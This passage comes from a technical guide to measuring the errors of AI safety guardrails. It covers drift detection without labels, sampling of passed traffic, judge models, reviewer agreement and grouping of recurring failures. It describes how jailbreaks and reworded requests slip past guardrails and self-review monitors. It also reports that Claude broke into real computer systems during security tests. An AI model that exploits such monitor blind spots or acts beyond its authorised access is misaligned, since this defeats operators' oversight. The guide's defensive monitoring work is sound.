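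Amoukou and colleagues use part of their labelled data to train the estimator and the rest to choose a cutoff above which an item counts as a likely error. The cutoff is set to catch as many real errors as possible while keeping correct items below 20 percent of those flagged. The monitor tracks the share of live items above the cutoff. It subtracts the share of wrongly flagged items found in the reference data, allows for chance, and raises an alarm if the result is higher than the reference period can explain. The test extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's method by using predicted errors in place of true ones, and it allows for continuous checking.

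The error estimators in Amoukou and colleagues' experiments were poor, typically explaining less than 30 percent of the variation in the errors. The monitor still worked fairly well, because it only had to separate likely errors from the rest. Across thousands of simulated changes to four datasets, it detected 83 percent of the harmful ones, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of the alarms were false.

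They also tested the monitor on more natural changes, using US census data. They trained a model on one state's 2014 data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then ran it on data from other states and years. The monitor detected only 48 percent of the harmful changes, but 2 percent of its alarms were false.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the share of items that are correct but flagged as likely errors does not grow. Amoukou and colleagues found that this was true about half the time. In the other cases, the share often grew by less than one percentage point, which they consider small. At the hypothetical service, one percent of traffic is 10,000 messages a day, almost twice the guardrail's total errors. The estimator also needs examples of misses to learn from, and most operators will have far fewer labelled misses than labelled false blocks.

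Amoukou and colleagues compared their monitor with Detectron on health-survey data. With about 8,600 items, Detectron detected 98 percent of harmful changes and their monitor detected 74 percent, but 60 percent of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4 percent of their monitor's. They explain that a method based on disagreement between classifiers, such as Detectron, can raise an alarm even when the main classifier is perfect. If the new items are unlike anything in the reference data, there is usually another classifier that fits the reference data equally well but disagrees about the new items.

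This objection applies at least partly to D3M. Its guarantee against false alarms covers only changes under which no well-fitting alternative disagrees more than before, so it would not cover Amoukou and colleagues' example. A guardrail that handled Singlish perfectly could still set off a D3M alarm when the service opened in Singapore. An operator might accept this false alarm, since the launch would be a good time to label some Singlish messages anyway.

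### The prevalence correction

The block rate can also produce an estimate, if the operator already knows the guardrail's recall and false-positive rate from labelled data. As before, the block rate equals prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides gives:

block rate − false-positive rate = prevalence × (recall − false-positive rate)

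Dividing by the last bracket leaves prevalence alone:

prevalence = (block rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

On a normal day, the hypothetical guardrail blocks 0.679 percent of messages. With a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, the formula gives the correct share of harmful messages, 0.179 / 89.5, or 0.2 percent. The operator can then estimate that the guardrail misses 10 percent of the 2,000 harmful messages, or 200.

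Suppose recall falls to 70 percent and the operator doesn't know. The block rate drops to 0.639 percent, and the formula, still using 90 percent, gives 0.139 / 89.5, or about 0.155 percent. The operator concludes that harmful messages have fallen from 2,000 to about 1,550 and that misses have fallen from 200 to 155. In fact there are still 2,000 harmful messages, and misses have tripled to 600. The block rate would have been the same if harmful traffic had fallen to 0.155 percent with recall unchanged.

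A change in the false-positive rate causes an even larger error. If the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 percent, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.42 percent, more than twice the true figure. If it falls to 0.3 percent, the result is slightly below zero. A negative prevalence is impossible, so it shows that the inputs are wrong, but most input errors produce plausible estimates.

The correction is therefore useful for tracking how much harm users attempt as long as the guardrail's error rates stay stable, but it cannot detect a change in those rates.

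### Why every method needs an assumption

The prevalence correction assumes label shift, where the share of harmful messages changes but harmful messages look the same as before. Other methods assume covariate shift, where the mix of messages changes but any given message is as likely to be harmful as before. The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates from the same data.

Imagine a crude guardrail that blocks every message containing the word "password" and passes everything else. The operator has 10,000 labelled messages from last month. This month there are 10,000 unlabelled ones, and the share containing the word has risen from 17 to 24 percent. Here are two explanations of the rise:

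| | Messages with the word | Harmful among them | Messages without it | Harmful among them (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month, labelled | 1,700 | 800 | 8,300 | 200 |
| This month, under covariate shift | 2,400 | 1,129 | 7,600 | 183 |
| This month, under label shift | 2,400 | 1,600 | 7,600 | 400 |

Under covariate shift, 47 percent of messages with the word and 2.4 percent of those without it are still harmful, so misses have fallen slightly. Under label shift, 80 percent of harmful messages and 10 percent of harmless ones still contain the word, so harmful messages must have doubled to 2,000, and misses have doubled too. More unlabelled data would not show which explanation is right, because the traffic would look the same under both.

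Garg and colleagues give a similar example and prove the general result. Even an operator with perfect knowledge of the labelled reference data and the new unlabelled data can determine accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions allow only one rule for how its labels depend on its inputs. If two rules fit everything the operator knows, any method must return the same estimate under both, although some classifier would be more accurate under one than under the other. So no method works for every kind of change, and Garg and colleagues say that this limit applies to ATC too.

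*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) makes a weaker assumption that can cover more cases. It lets the labels and a few input features change, as long as the distribution of the other features given those stays the same. On datasets with natural changes, the method reduced estimation error by up to 66 percent compared with standard approaches. It might suit the launch in Singapore, where the mix of languages and the share of harmful messages change together, but it would not suit a new jailbreak, because that changes how harmful messages are worded within a language.

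Choosing the wrong assumption can be worse than making no estimate. In Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, the example is a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, or because a failed database operation replaces some activity counts with zeros. Leest and colleagues simulated both and compared two estimates of the model's F1-score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Importance weighting assumes that the customers changed, so it gives more weight to past customers who resemble current ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the records changed, so it matches current records to past customers and keeps their labels. These were the average errors, next to those from assuming that the F1-score had not changed at all:

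| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity counts were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but when both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed would have given a better estimate than either method.

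A guardrail can have the same problem. If the messages it receives become shorter, users may be writing shorter messages, or the software may have started truncating long ones. Only truncation hides harmful passages from the guardrail. Leest and colleagues recommend recording what each step of the data pipeline does, so that the operator knows which change to simulate on labelled data. Comparing the length of each message before and after processing would show whether the software is truncating them.

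### Confident misses

These methods do worst when the guardrail confidently passes harmful messages. Suppose a new jailbreak adds 400 misses a day at the hypothetical service, and each scores 0.01, like the attack strings that fooled DeBERTa in Leong's experiments. Those messages add only four to the number of misses estimated by summing the scores. ATC counts all 400 verdicts as correct, because their confidence of 0.99 is above any likely cutoff. If the jailbreak messages replace requests that used to get borderline scores, ATC's accuracy estimate rises.

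D3M may do no better, because its variants differ only in the last layer. If the earlier layers represent the jailbreak like a harmless message, the variants will probably all let it through. An error estimator could detect the jailbreak if it resembles past misses, but a new kind of jailbreak may not resemble them. Confident errors can also affect a large share of traffic at once, as they did in Sahoo and colleagues' simulated model updates.

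Estimates without labels are therefore more useful for errors the classifier makes with low confidence. If customers start writing in a dialect that the guardrail can only partly interpret, many scores will move towards the threshold, and most of these methods will detect the change.

### What access each method needs

Some operators run their own guardrail and can modify it, while others buy one that returns only a score or a verdict. This limits which methods they can use:

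| Method | What it needs from the guardrail | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the scores | Scores | Labelled data to calibrate the scores |
| ATC | Scores | Labelled reference messages |
| Prevalence correction | Verdicts | Known recall and false-positive rate |
| Trained error estimator | Verdicts | Message text and labelled errors |
| D3M | Internal features and a special last layer | Held-out normal messages |

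Only D3M needs access to the guardrail's internals. Nguyen and colleagues state that D3M does not work for classifiers that rely on prompting, which rules out many guardrails built from general-purpose language models. An operator without that access can run a second guardrail and count how often the two verdicts differ, but this simpler measure of disagreement can be inaccurate. Garg and colleagues used the disagreement between two separately trained models to estimate the error rate, and the estimate was off by 16.7 points on the toxicity data.

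An operator can test any of these estimates on past months that have labels before relying on it. A method that would have missed last year's known failures is unlikely to catch the next one. Success on past months is weaker evidence that a method will work, since the next change may be of a different kind.

Running two methods with different assumptions also takes little extra work, and a large gap between their estimates shows where labels would help most. In the "password" example, either 2.4 or 5.3 percent of the passed messages are harmful, depending on which explanation is correct. A random sample of 500 of those messages would be expected to contain about 12 harmful ones in the first case and 26 in the second.

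## Measuring misses by labelling a sample of traffic

A few hundred labels are enough in the "password" example because several percent of the messages that crude guardrail passes are harmful. At the hypothetical service, the share is 0.02 percent, or 200 misses among 993,210 passed messages. To measure recall there, the operator has to find some of those misses, and the cost depends heavily on which messages are labelled and who labels them.

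### What labels on blocked messages can show

Reviewers often start with blocked messages because there are so few of them. If they label a random 500 of the service's 6,790 daily blocks, they should find about 133 harmful messages, a precision of about 27 percent. At that rate, roughly 1,800 of the day's blocks are correct and 5,000 are false. The operator also gets a good estimate of the false-positive rate, about 0.5 percent, because almost all of the day's million messages are harmless.

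Labels on blocked messages can't measure recall, because none of those messages are misses. If users send 2,000 harmful messages a day and recall falls from 90 to 70 percent, daily catches drop from 1,800 to 1,400 and precision drops from 27 to 22 percent. Both would drop by the same amount if recall stayed at 90 percent and users sent only 1,556 harmful messages a day.

Because precision depends on prevalence, the same guardrail would have a precision of 99.4 percent on a test set that is half harmful. This dependence also affects a classifier that OpenAI (2026) released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI published it with a model card, which describes a model's training, performance and limits. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a post from a nonprofit that builds free safety tools, notes that OpenAI used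 the card to explain why precision can be very different on real traffic than on a held-out test set.

OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second estimate follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52 percent as many flags makes precision 1.9 times as high. Neither estimate gives recall, and if the old tool missed 40 percent of abusive images, the new one could miss 40 percent too.

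Some early users of the classifier reported their own results. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one counts reviewers' confirmations and the other counts bans, and the companies have different users.

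OpenAI could measure recall only on images it already knew were abusive. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal flagged 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. A single overall figure could hide this gap. If one image in ten were tagged as Black and recall on the rest were 87 percent, overall recall would still be 84 percent.

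Rodriguez and colleagues add that the gap matters for live traffic only if the test set resembles that traffic. An archive of past cases contains only material that somebody found, so it may leave out the kinds that are hardest to detect. Most operators have no such archive for fraud or jailbreaks, so they have to look for misses in the traffic their classifiers let through.

### A random sample of passed messages

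A random sample of 10,000 of the service's passed messages should contain about two misses when recall is 90 percent and about six when it is 70 percent. Counts this small vary enough by chance that the two cases are hard to tell apart. An alarm set at six or more misses would go off falsely in about 1.7 percent of samples taken when recall is 90 percent, and would catch a fall to 70 percent only about 55 percent of the time.

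If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per message, labelling one such sample takes 83 hours. Two full-time reviewers could label about one sample a week and would need about two weeks on average to detect the fall.

A single sample also gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the reviewers find two misses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the day's total runs from about 24 to about 717. With 1,800 catches, recall could then be anywhere from 72 to 99 percent. If they find none, the operator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that there were fewer than about 300 misses. Estimating the total to within 20 percent would take about 480,000 labels.

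Social networks have the same difficulty when they estimate how much of what people see breaks the rules. Meta labels samples of content and publishes a 95 percent range, giving the example of 18 to 20 violating views per 10,000 for nudity and sexual activity. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 labelled views to produce a range that narrow. For violations that people rarely see, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

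### Sampling by score

Many misses probably scored just below the threshold, so reviewers can find more of them by labelling the highest-scoring passed messages. Suppose the highest-scoring 1 percent of passed messages, or 9,932 messages, contains 60 percent of the misses. That is 120 misses on a normal day, so reviewers who label 1,000 random messages from this group should find about 12. If recall falls to 70 percent and the group still contains 60 percent of the misses, they should find about 36 with the same number of labels.

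This alarm is far better and takes a tenth of the work. If it is set to go off at 22 or more misses, it would give a false alarm in about 0.6 percent of normal samples and would catch the fall more than 99 percent of the time.

But it works only if the new misses score high. Suppose the fall comes from the jailbreak in the earlier example, with 400 extra misses a day that all score near 0.01. The top 1 percent still contains 120 misses, reviewers still find about 12, and the operator concludes that nothing has changed, although misses have tripled. Labelling more of the top 1 percent would not help, because no calculation on the selected messages can account for messages that had no chance of selection. Some labels have to come from a random sample of the remaining 99 percent.

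### Recovering the total

The operator can combine the two samples by counting each miss in proportion to how unlikely reviewers were to see it:

estimated misses = sum, over all misses found, of 1 / (chance of selecting that message)

If the operator labels one in ten messages from a group, each miss found there counts as ten. Adding up these weighted misses across all groups gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of total misses. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples, if every message has some chance of selection, the operator knows that chance, and the labels are right. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, because they affect only which messages reviewers see.

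Here is how it works with 10,000 labels:

| Passed traffic | Messages | Labelled | Each miss found counts as | Expected finds, normal day | Expected finds, low-scoring jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent by score | 9,932 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 12 | 12 |
| Other 99 percent | 983,278 | 9,000 | 109 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

Suppose, on a day when the jailbreak is spreading, reviewers find 12 misses in the first group and 4 in the second. The estimate is 12 × 9.9 + 4 × 109, or about 556 misses, close to the true 600.

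On a normal day, this estimate is about as precise as one from 20,000 purely random labels. Halving the number of labels is useful, but the gain is smaller than one might expect from the high-score alarm, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 misses scattered among the other 983,000 messages. The table's split of 1,000 and 9,000 labels is already close to the best, and moving more labels to the top 1 percent would make the total less precise.

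It also makes sense to monitor the two groups separately, because each miss that happens to be sampled from the larger group adds 109 to the estimated total, which makes the total vary widely between samples. An alarm at four or more misses in that group alone would go off falsely in about 0.7 percent of samples and detect the jailbreak in about 64 percent.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system of this type at Pinterest. A machine-learning model helps choose a random sample, a language model labels it, and the system produces daily prevalence estimates with confidence intervals. Pinterest calls the estimates design-consistent, meaning they approach the true value as the sample grows, because the weights come from known selection probabilities. The team checks the labels against a "gold set" and has analysed how labelling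 errors and the system's settings affect the results. An operator could adapt the method to a guardrail, because misses in passed traffic, like violating content on a platform, are a tiny share of a large total.

Such a system can raise the chance of selection smoothly with the score instead of using two groups. The chance then needs a lower limit, because if a message with a score near zero was selected at a chance of one in 100,000 and turned out to be a miss, it would add 100,000 misses to the day's estimate.

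Pinterest also breaks one sample down in many ways, for instance to see where prevalence is highest. When misses are as rare as in the hypothetical service, small groups need their own samples. In the earlier example, falling recall on Singlish raises misses in that group from 2 to 14 a day. A random sample of 10,000 messages from all passed traffic would include only about 100 in Singlish, and probably none of the 14 misses.

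### Judge models and their false flags

A judge model can label 10,000 messages in minutes and reduce the number of private conversations people have to read. But a judge that is good enough for many purposes can be useless for counting rare misses. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages and correctly flags 80 percent of misses. In a random sample of 10,000 passed messages, it will flag about 102 on a normal day, 100 of them by mistake, and about 105 after the classifier's recall falls to 70 percent. That increase of 3 is smaller than the random variation in the count, which is about 10.

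An operator who believed every flag would estimate 10,000 misses a day instead of 200, and a recall of 15 percent. Subtracting the expected false flags, as in the prevalence correction, is also risky, because if the judge's false-positive rate were 1.1 percent instead of the assumed 1 percent, the operator would count about 1,000 nonexistent misses.

It is better to have people check the messages the judge flags. The judge could label 100,000 passed messages and send the 1,000 or so it flags to reviewers, who would find about 16 real misses on a normal day and 48 after the fall, a difference that chance would rarely hide. Reviewing them would take eight or nine hours, about as long as labelling 1,000 messages from the top of the score range, but it can also find misses that the guardrail scored near zero. A second detector, such as Anthropic's self-assessment, could select messages for review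 in the same way.

Reviewers who read only the messages the judge flags can't find what it missed. This is a serious weakness if the judge and the guardrail are similar language models, because wording that gets past one may well get past the other. Reviewers should therefore also label a random sample of the messages the judge passed, using the same weighting as before. They will rarely find a miss in that sample, so it can reveal only a large failure. The operator can also run the judge on misses found in other ways, such as through user reports or by outside researchers, and count how many it flags.

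### Correcting a judge with human labels

When the errors are more common, a small human sample can correct the judge's labels on a large one. This technique is called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

For example, the judge might label all 6,790 of the service's blocked messages and call 2,400 of them harmful, or 35.3 percent. People then label a random 500 of the same messages. They call 133 harmful (26.6 percent), while the judge calls 175 harmful (35 percent). The judge's figure is therefore 8.4 points too high, and subtracting this from 35.3 percent gives a corrected precision of 26.9 percent.

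The operator could have used the 500 human labels alone, which give an estimate of 26.6 percent. The judge makes the estimate more precise because the differences between judge and human labels vary less than the human labels. If the two disagree on 60 of the 500 messages, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) falls from 2.0 to 1.5 percentage points. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 860 human labels.

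*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* turns this into a continuous monitor, known as PPRM. It builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which uses only true labels. In the main experiments it works like this:

1. Before monitoring begins, people label items from a normal period, and the operator calculates an upper limit on the normal error rate and chooses how large an increase to tolerate.
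2. At each step, a person labels one new item. The judge labels that item and 15 others.
3. The program takes the share of the 15 items that the judge counts as errors and multiplies it by a weight. It then adds 1 if the person found an error in the human-labelled item, and subtracts the weight if the judge did.
4. It averages these estimates over all steps so far and subtracts a margin for chance, which is large enough to allow for checking at every step.
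5. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than the normal upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

The weight controls how much the estimate depends on the judge. The program calculates it from the previous 60 steps, and it is larger when the judge's labels agree more closely with the human ones. Because the weight never depends on the current items, the judge's bias cancels out on average, even if the judge is poor. The limit on false alarms therefore holds without any assumption about the judge's accuracy, unlike the guarantees of the label-free methods. But the limit in these experiments was generally 25 percent, so up to one monitor in four could raise a false alarm at some point, and a stricter limit would delay real alarms.

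The test of PPRM used a small language model that answered benchmark questions and, after step 200, received questions it could not answer. Its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 500, and a monitor using only the human labels did so at about step 530. Adding the judge therefore reduced the number of human labels needed after step 280 from about 250 to about 220. The alarm came earlier with a stronger judge, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with about step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

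In a test on increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor with only human labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. The experiments covered question answering, images and radio signals, but not guardrails.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over all steps since the start. Suppose a monitor has run for six months without trouble when the error rate suddenly rises by twice the tolerated amount. The average since the start won't pass the limit for another six months. An operator can restart the monitor every few weeks to prevent this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

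*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the software library glide, simulates a customer-service assistant. Each week, a judge checks 100 conversations for made-up facts and people review 20 of them. The team wants an alarm if the true rate of conversations with made-up facts rises above 30 percent. In a simulation where the rate stayed at 28 percent, a fresh test every week gave four false alarms in 50 weeks, and the PPRM monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30 percent in week 18, but the monitor raised its alarm only in week 38, when the rate was about 55 percent. The average since the start had passed 30 percent in about week 25, so averaging accounts for roughly a third of the delay, and the rest comes from having only 20 human labels a week.

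Misses at the hypothetical service are much rarer than errors in any of these tests. On a random sample of passed traffic, PPRM's formula would give the labels from the judge described earlier a weight of only about 0.015. Those labels would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 1 percent, because nearly all of the judge's flags are false. Within the top 1 percent of passed traffic by score, where about one message in 80 is a miss, the same judge would reduce the variance by more than a third. The gain may be smaller in practice, since a judge is most likely to mislabel borderline messages. PPRM therefore seems better suited to blocked messages and high-scoring passed ones than to a random sample of all passed traffic.

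### When reviewers disagree

Every correction so far assumes human labels are correct, but Meta cautions that its labellers sometimes mark violations as harmless and harmless content as violating. When misses are rare, even careful reviewers can distort the count. If they mark one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful, a random sample of 10,000 passed messages will produce about 10 false misses along with the 2 real ones. Operators should routinely have a second reviewer check all 12, which takes only a few minutes.

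Reviewers may also mark a harmful message as harmless, and this mistake is harder to find because it is buried among thousands of messages marked harmless. Someone who has read 2,000 harmless messages in a row may well skim past a harmful one. The operator can mix known harmful messages into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 45 of 50, the number of misses they find in real traffic is probably at least 10 percent too low, since the planted messages are likely to be easier to recognise. Mixing in blocked messages also helps, because reviewers who know that the guardrail passed everything in the queue may start to assume that everything is harmless.

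The share of messages on which two reviewers agree can look excellent even when they agree on almost nothing that matters. Suppose each marks 10 of the 10,000 messages as harmful, but only 2 of those are the same. They agree on 99.84 percent of messages, yet between them they marked 18 messages and share only 2. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

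A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two reviewers who each mark 0.1 percent of messages at random would agree 99.80 percent of the time, so kappa here is only about 0.2.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest checks label quality against a "Golden Set" of examples that subject experts curate and the company treats as the correct answers. Pinterest uses the set to compare the cost and performance of language models as labellers, improve their prompts, manage policy changes, and check its prevalence figures. An operator could have its reviewers and its judge relabel such a set every month. If misses in live traffic double in the same month that reviewers become stricter on the fixed set, at least part of the increase probably comes from the reviewers.

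Experts can disagree as well, often because the policy does not cover the case. A message that asks how a well-known scam works may come from a fraudster or from someone who wants to avoid the scam, and more training for reviewers won't reveal which. The operator can report a range instead of taking a majority vote, which would hide the disagreement. If reviewers agree that 7 of the 12 misses from the top 1 percent are harmful and split on the other 5, the top 1 percent contains about 70 misses under the narrower reading of the policy and about 119 under the broader one. Changing the threshold or retraining the classifier can't resolve those five cases until someone responsible for the policy chooses a reading.

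## Finding failures that repeat

An audit shows the operator how many messages the guardrail got wrong, but the right response also depends on what those messages have in common. Suppose reviewers at the hypothetical service confirm 40 misses in each of two weeks. In the first week, all 40 come from users who ask for a phishing email and claim that it is for a staff training course. The guardrail scored every one below 0.05. In the second week, the 40 misses have nothing obvious in common. One is a threat in Portuguese slang, and another is a request for instructions on forging a payslip. Of the 40, 25 scored between 0.4 and the threshold of 0.5.

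Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch those 25 but cause more false blocks. It would catch none of the phishing requests, and a threshold low enough to catch them would block a lot of harmless traffic. The guardrail needs examples of the training-course disguise, along with genuine requests for training material that it should pass. That one repair might stop all 40 phishing requests and hundreds like them. Repairing the 40 unrelated misses one by one would take far more work and prevent much less. Those misses may not indicate a new problem, because this guardrail misses 200 messages on a normal day.

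The operator also needs to know who sent the messages. If one person pasted the same phishing prompt 40 times, suspending that account would stop the current abuse, but the disguise would still work for anyone else who tried it.

### Where suspected errors come from

Audit labels and successful appeals are the best place to start because someone has already checked them. But they are few, and almost all appeals are about false blocks. To find many more possible errors, the operator can run a stronger or newer model on the same traffic and collect the messages on which it disagrees with the guardrail.

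*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for its customer-facing AI agents. Uber's guardrail blocks attacks and, for some agents, requests unrelated to the agent's job. Before a new version of an agent's rules takes effect, Uber runs it silently on a sample of live traffic and records where its verdicts differ from the current version's. A stronger judge model also labels production examples without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. People then check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements before Uber counts any as errors.

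Pal and colleagues treat disagreements as cases to investigate, not as an estimate of the error rate. The disagreement rate can differ greatly from the error rate. In the earlier example, the judge disagreed with the guardrail on about 1 percent of passed messages, fifty times the true share of misses. If the operator replaced the judge with a more cautious one, disagreements might double without any change in the guardrail.

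Repeated attempts by one account can also reveal failures. Someone whose request scores 0.95 and is blocked may reword it until a version scores 0.4 and passes. The operator can search for passed messages that closely resemble one the guardrail blocked from the same account in the preceding hour. The two verdicts are probably inconsistent, but a reviewer has to decide which one is wrong, because the user could be a fraudster trying to get past the guardrail or a nurse whose question about overdoses it blocked by mistake.

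Counting attempts per account does not work well against people who use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million of Claude's replies as training material for their own models. That is an average of about 670 replies per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. The operator has to compare messages across accounts to find a campaign like this.

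### Claude's reviews of its own conversations

Self-assessment, in which Claude reviews each conversation right after replying, flags far more suspected failures. Zhang and colleagues have Claude explain each assessment in one sentence, which makes the flags easier to group.

A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that a program groups Anthropic's flags by customer organisation every night, and that accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team. It also says that in one investigation, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September 2026, Anthropic used self-assessment to trace a group that was writing scripts with Claude Code to run large-scale romance and investment scams.

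Grouping helps explain how a detector with so many false positives can find large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The hypothetical service has 45 business customers who send about 4,300 messages a day each. At the 1 percent false-positive rate measured on Claude Fable 5, each customer has about 43 false flags a day, give or take 7. Suppose one customer starts sending 300 harmful messages a day. If self-assessment flags 78 percent of them, the share it reached on Fable 5 when compared with a stronger classifier, the customer's total rises by 234 to about 277. Reviewers couldn't read all the flags, but the increase is large enough to show that this customer needs a closer look. A company that trains security staff might have just as many flags for harmless reasons, so someone still has to read a few conversations.

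According to 凤凰网, the assessments add less than 2 percent to the computing power needed for Claude's replies, whereas some separate safety classifiers use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. Larger models catch far more violations. In tests of four models at the same 1 percent false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16 percent of violations and the largest caught 96 percent. An operator with a small chatbot model probably won't get results like Anthropic's.

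A model that judges its own replies may have the same blind spots as when it wrote them. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier is at least isolated from the jailbreak that worked on the main model. With self-assessment, the same model reads the jailbreak again and has to recognize it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

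Anthropic's own testing supports this objection. Using self-assessment to block attacks in real time cut the attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent, so more than half of the attacks still drew a harmful reply that the model's review missed. 凤凰网 explains that blocking shows attackers which wording fails, so they can keep trying others. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background, where attackers get no such feedback. That makes it harder to search for wording that fools the review, but a jailbreak can still fool it by luck.

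Self-assessment may also miss harm that Claude Mythos Preview does not recognise, because Claude learned to write the assessments from examples produced by that stronger model. Anthropic checked a related weakness by removing all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing type of harm hardly fell, which suggests that Claude was using a general understanding of harm and not just copying the examples. This test can't reveal harm that neither model recognises.

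### From suspects to patterns

Suppose the service has collected 3,000 suspected errors in a week. Before anyone reads them, a program should remove the copies, so that one popular jailbreak does not fill an afternoon of review. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, the program can compare the three-word phrases in two messages:

overlap = phrases that appear in both messages / phrases that appear in either

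If two messages each have 50 different phrases and share 40, the overlap is 40/60, or about 0.67. The operator might treat anything above 0.6 as a copy and keep one example. It should still record how many copies there were and how many accounts sent them. Pal and colleagues also limit how many examples can come from one source, so a single user can't dominate the sample.

The next step is to group the remaining messages by meaning. A program can turn each message into an embedding and put messages with similar embeddings together. Embeddings mostly reflect subject, but a repeated failure may have little to do with subject. If people use the training-course disguise to ask for phishing emails, malware and fake invoices, grouping by subject will split one failure into three groups. It is therefore worth also grouping the messages by a short explanation of why the classifier might have misjudged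 each one, such as those that self-assessment produces.

A language model can then read some examples from each group and describe what they have in common. The model may invent a common feature, so it should have to quote the words that support its description. Wu uses a similar rule in an automated check on reports written by an agent system. If the judge model cites evidence that does not appear word for word in the report, the program discards it. Wu's judge had once wrongly flagged a complete report as cut off mid-word, because the program had shown it only the first 2,000 characters.

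A person should confirm each group by labelling a random sample of it. If 19 of 20 sampled messages are real errors, the share of errors in the whole group is probably between 75 and nearly 100 percent. If only 8 of 20 are, the group may be a mixture, or the policy may be unclear about this kind of message.

The number of suspects in a group is a poor measure of how often the failure happens in live traffic, because it depends on where the operator looked and grows if reviewers label more messages. To estimate how often the failure happens, the operator can turn the group's description into a search and run it over all of the week's traffic. A lightweight program first picks out anything that might match, and a language model reads only those messages.

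Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a very large search of this type, though for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests rather than for guardrail errors. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic later discovered that it had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

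An operator can check a search by writing it from half of the confirmed examples in a group and seeing whether it finds the other half. The operator should also run the same search on earlier weeks, so that a change in the search is not mistaken for a trend.

Here is what the service might have at the end of an invented week:

| Group | Matches | Real errors in a sample of 20 | Estimated errors | Week before | Accounts |
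|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses: phishing emails "for staff training" | 295 | 19 | 280 | 90 | 160 |
| Misses: scripts for romance scams | 141 | 17 | 120 | 115 | 1 |
| Misses: threats written as song lyrics | 150 | 8 | 60 | 65 | 140 |
| False blocks: homework about viruses | 2,100 | 20 | 2,100 | 2,050 | 1,900 |

Sorting by the estimated number of errors would put the virus homework at the top, although wrongly blocking a pupil is much less serious than helping someone write a successful phishing email. False blocks are so much more common than misses at this service that they would nearly always come first. It makes more sense to rank the two kinds of error separately and multiply the number of misses by a rating of how much harm each could do. That rating is a judgment, so someone responsible for the policy should set it before seeing the week's results.

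The phishing group is the most urgent because it has tripled in a week and involves 160 accounts, so the disguise is probably spreading. The romance scams all come from one account, so the operator can suspend it the same day and then work on the guardrail. The song lyrics should go to whoever writes the policy, because reviewers judged most of them harmless. The virus homework group is stable and probably comes from a rule that is too broad. Anthropic dealt with a similar group of false blocks by rewriting its biology classifier's rules to describe in detail which benign uses are allowed.

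### A test for each known failure

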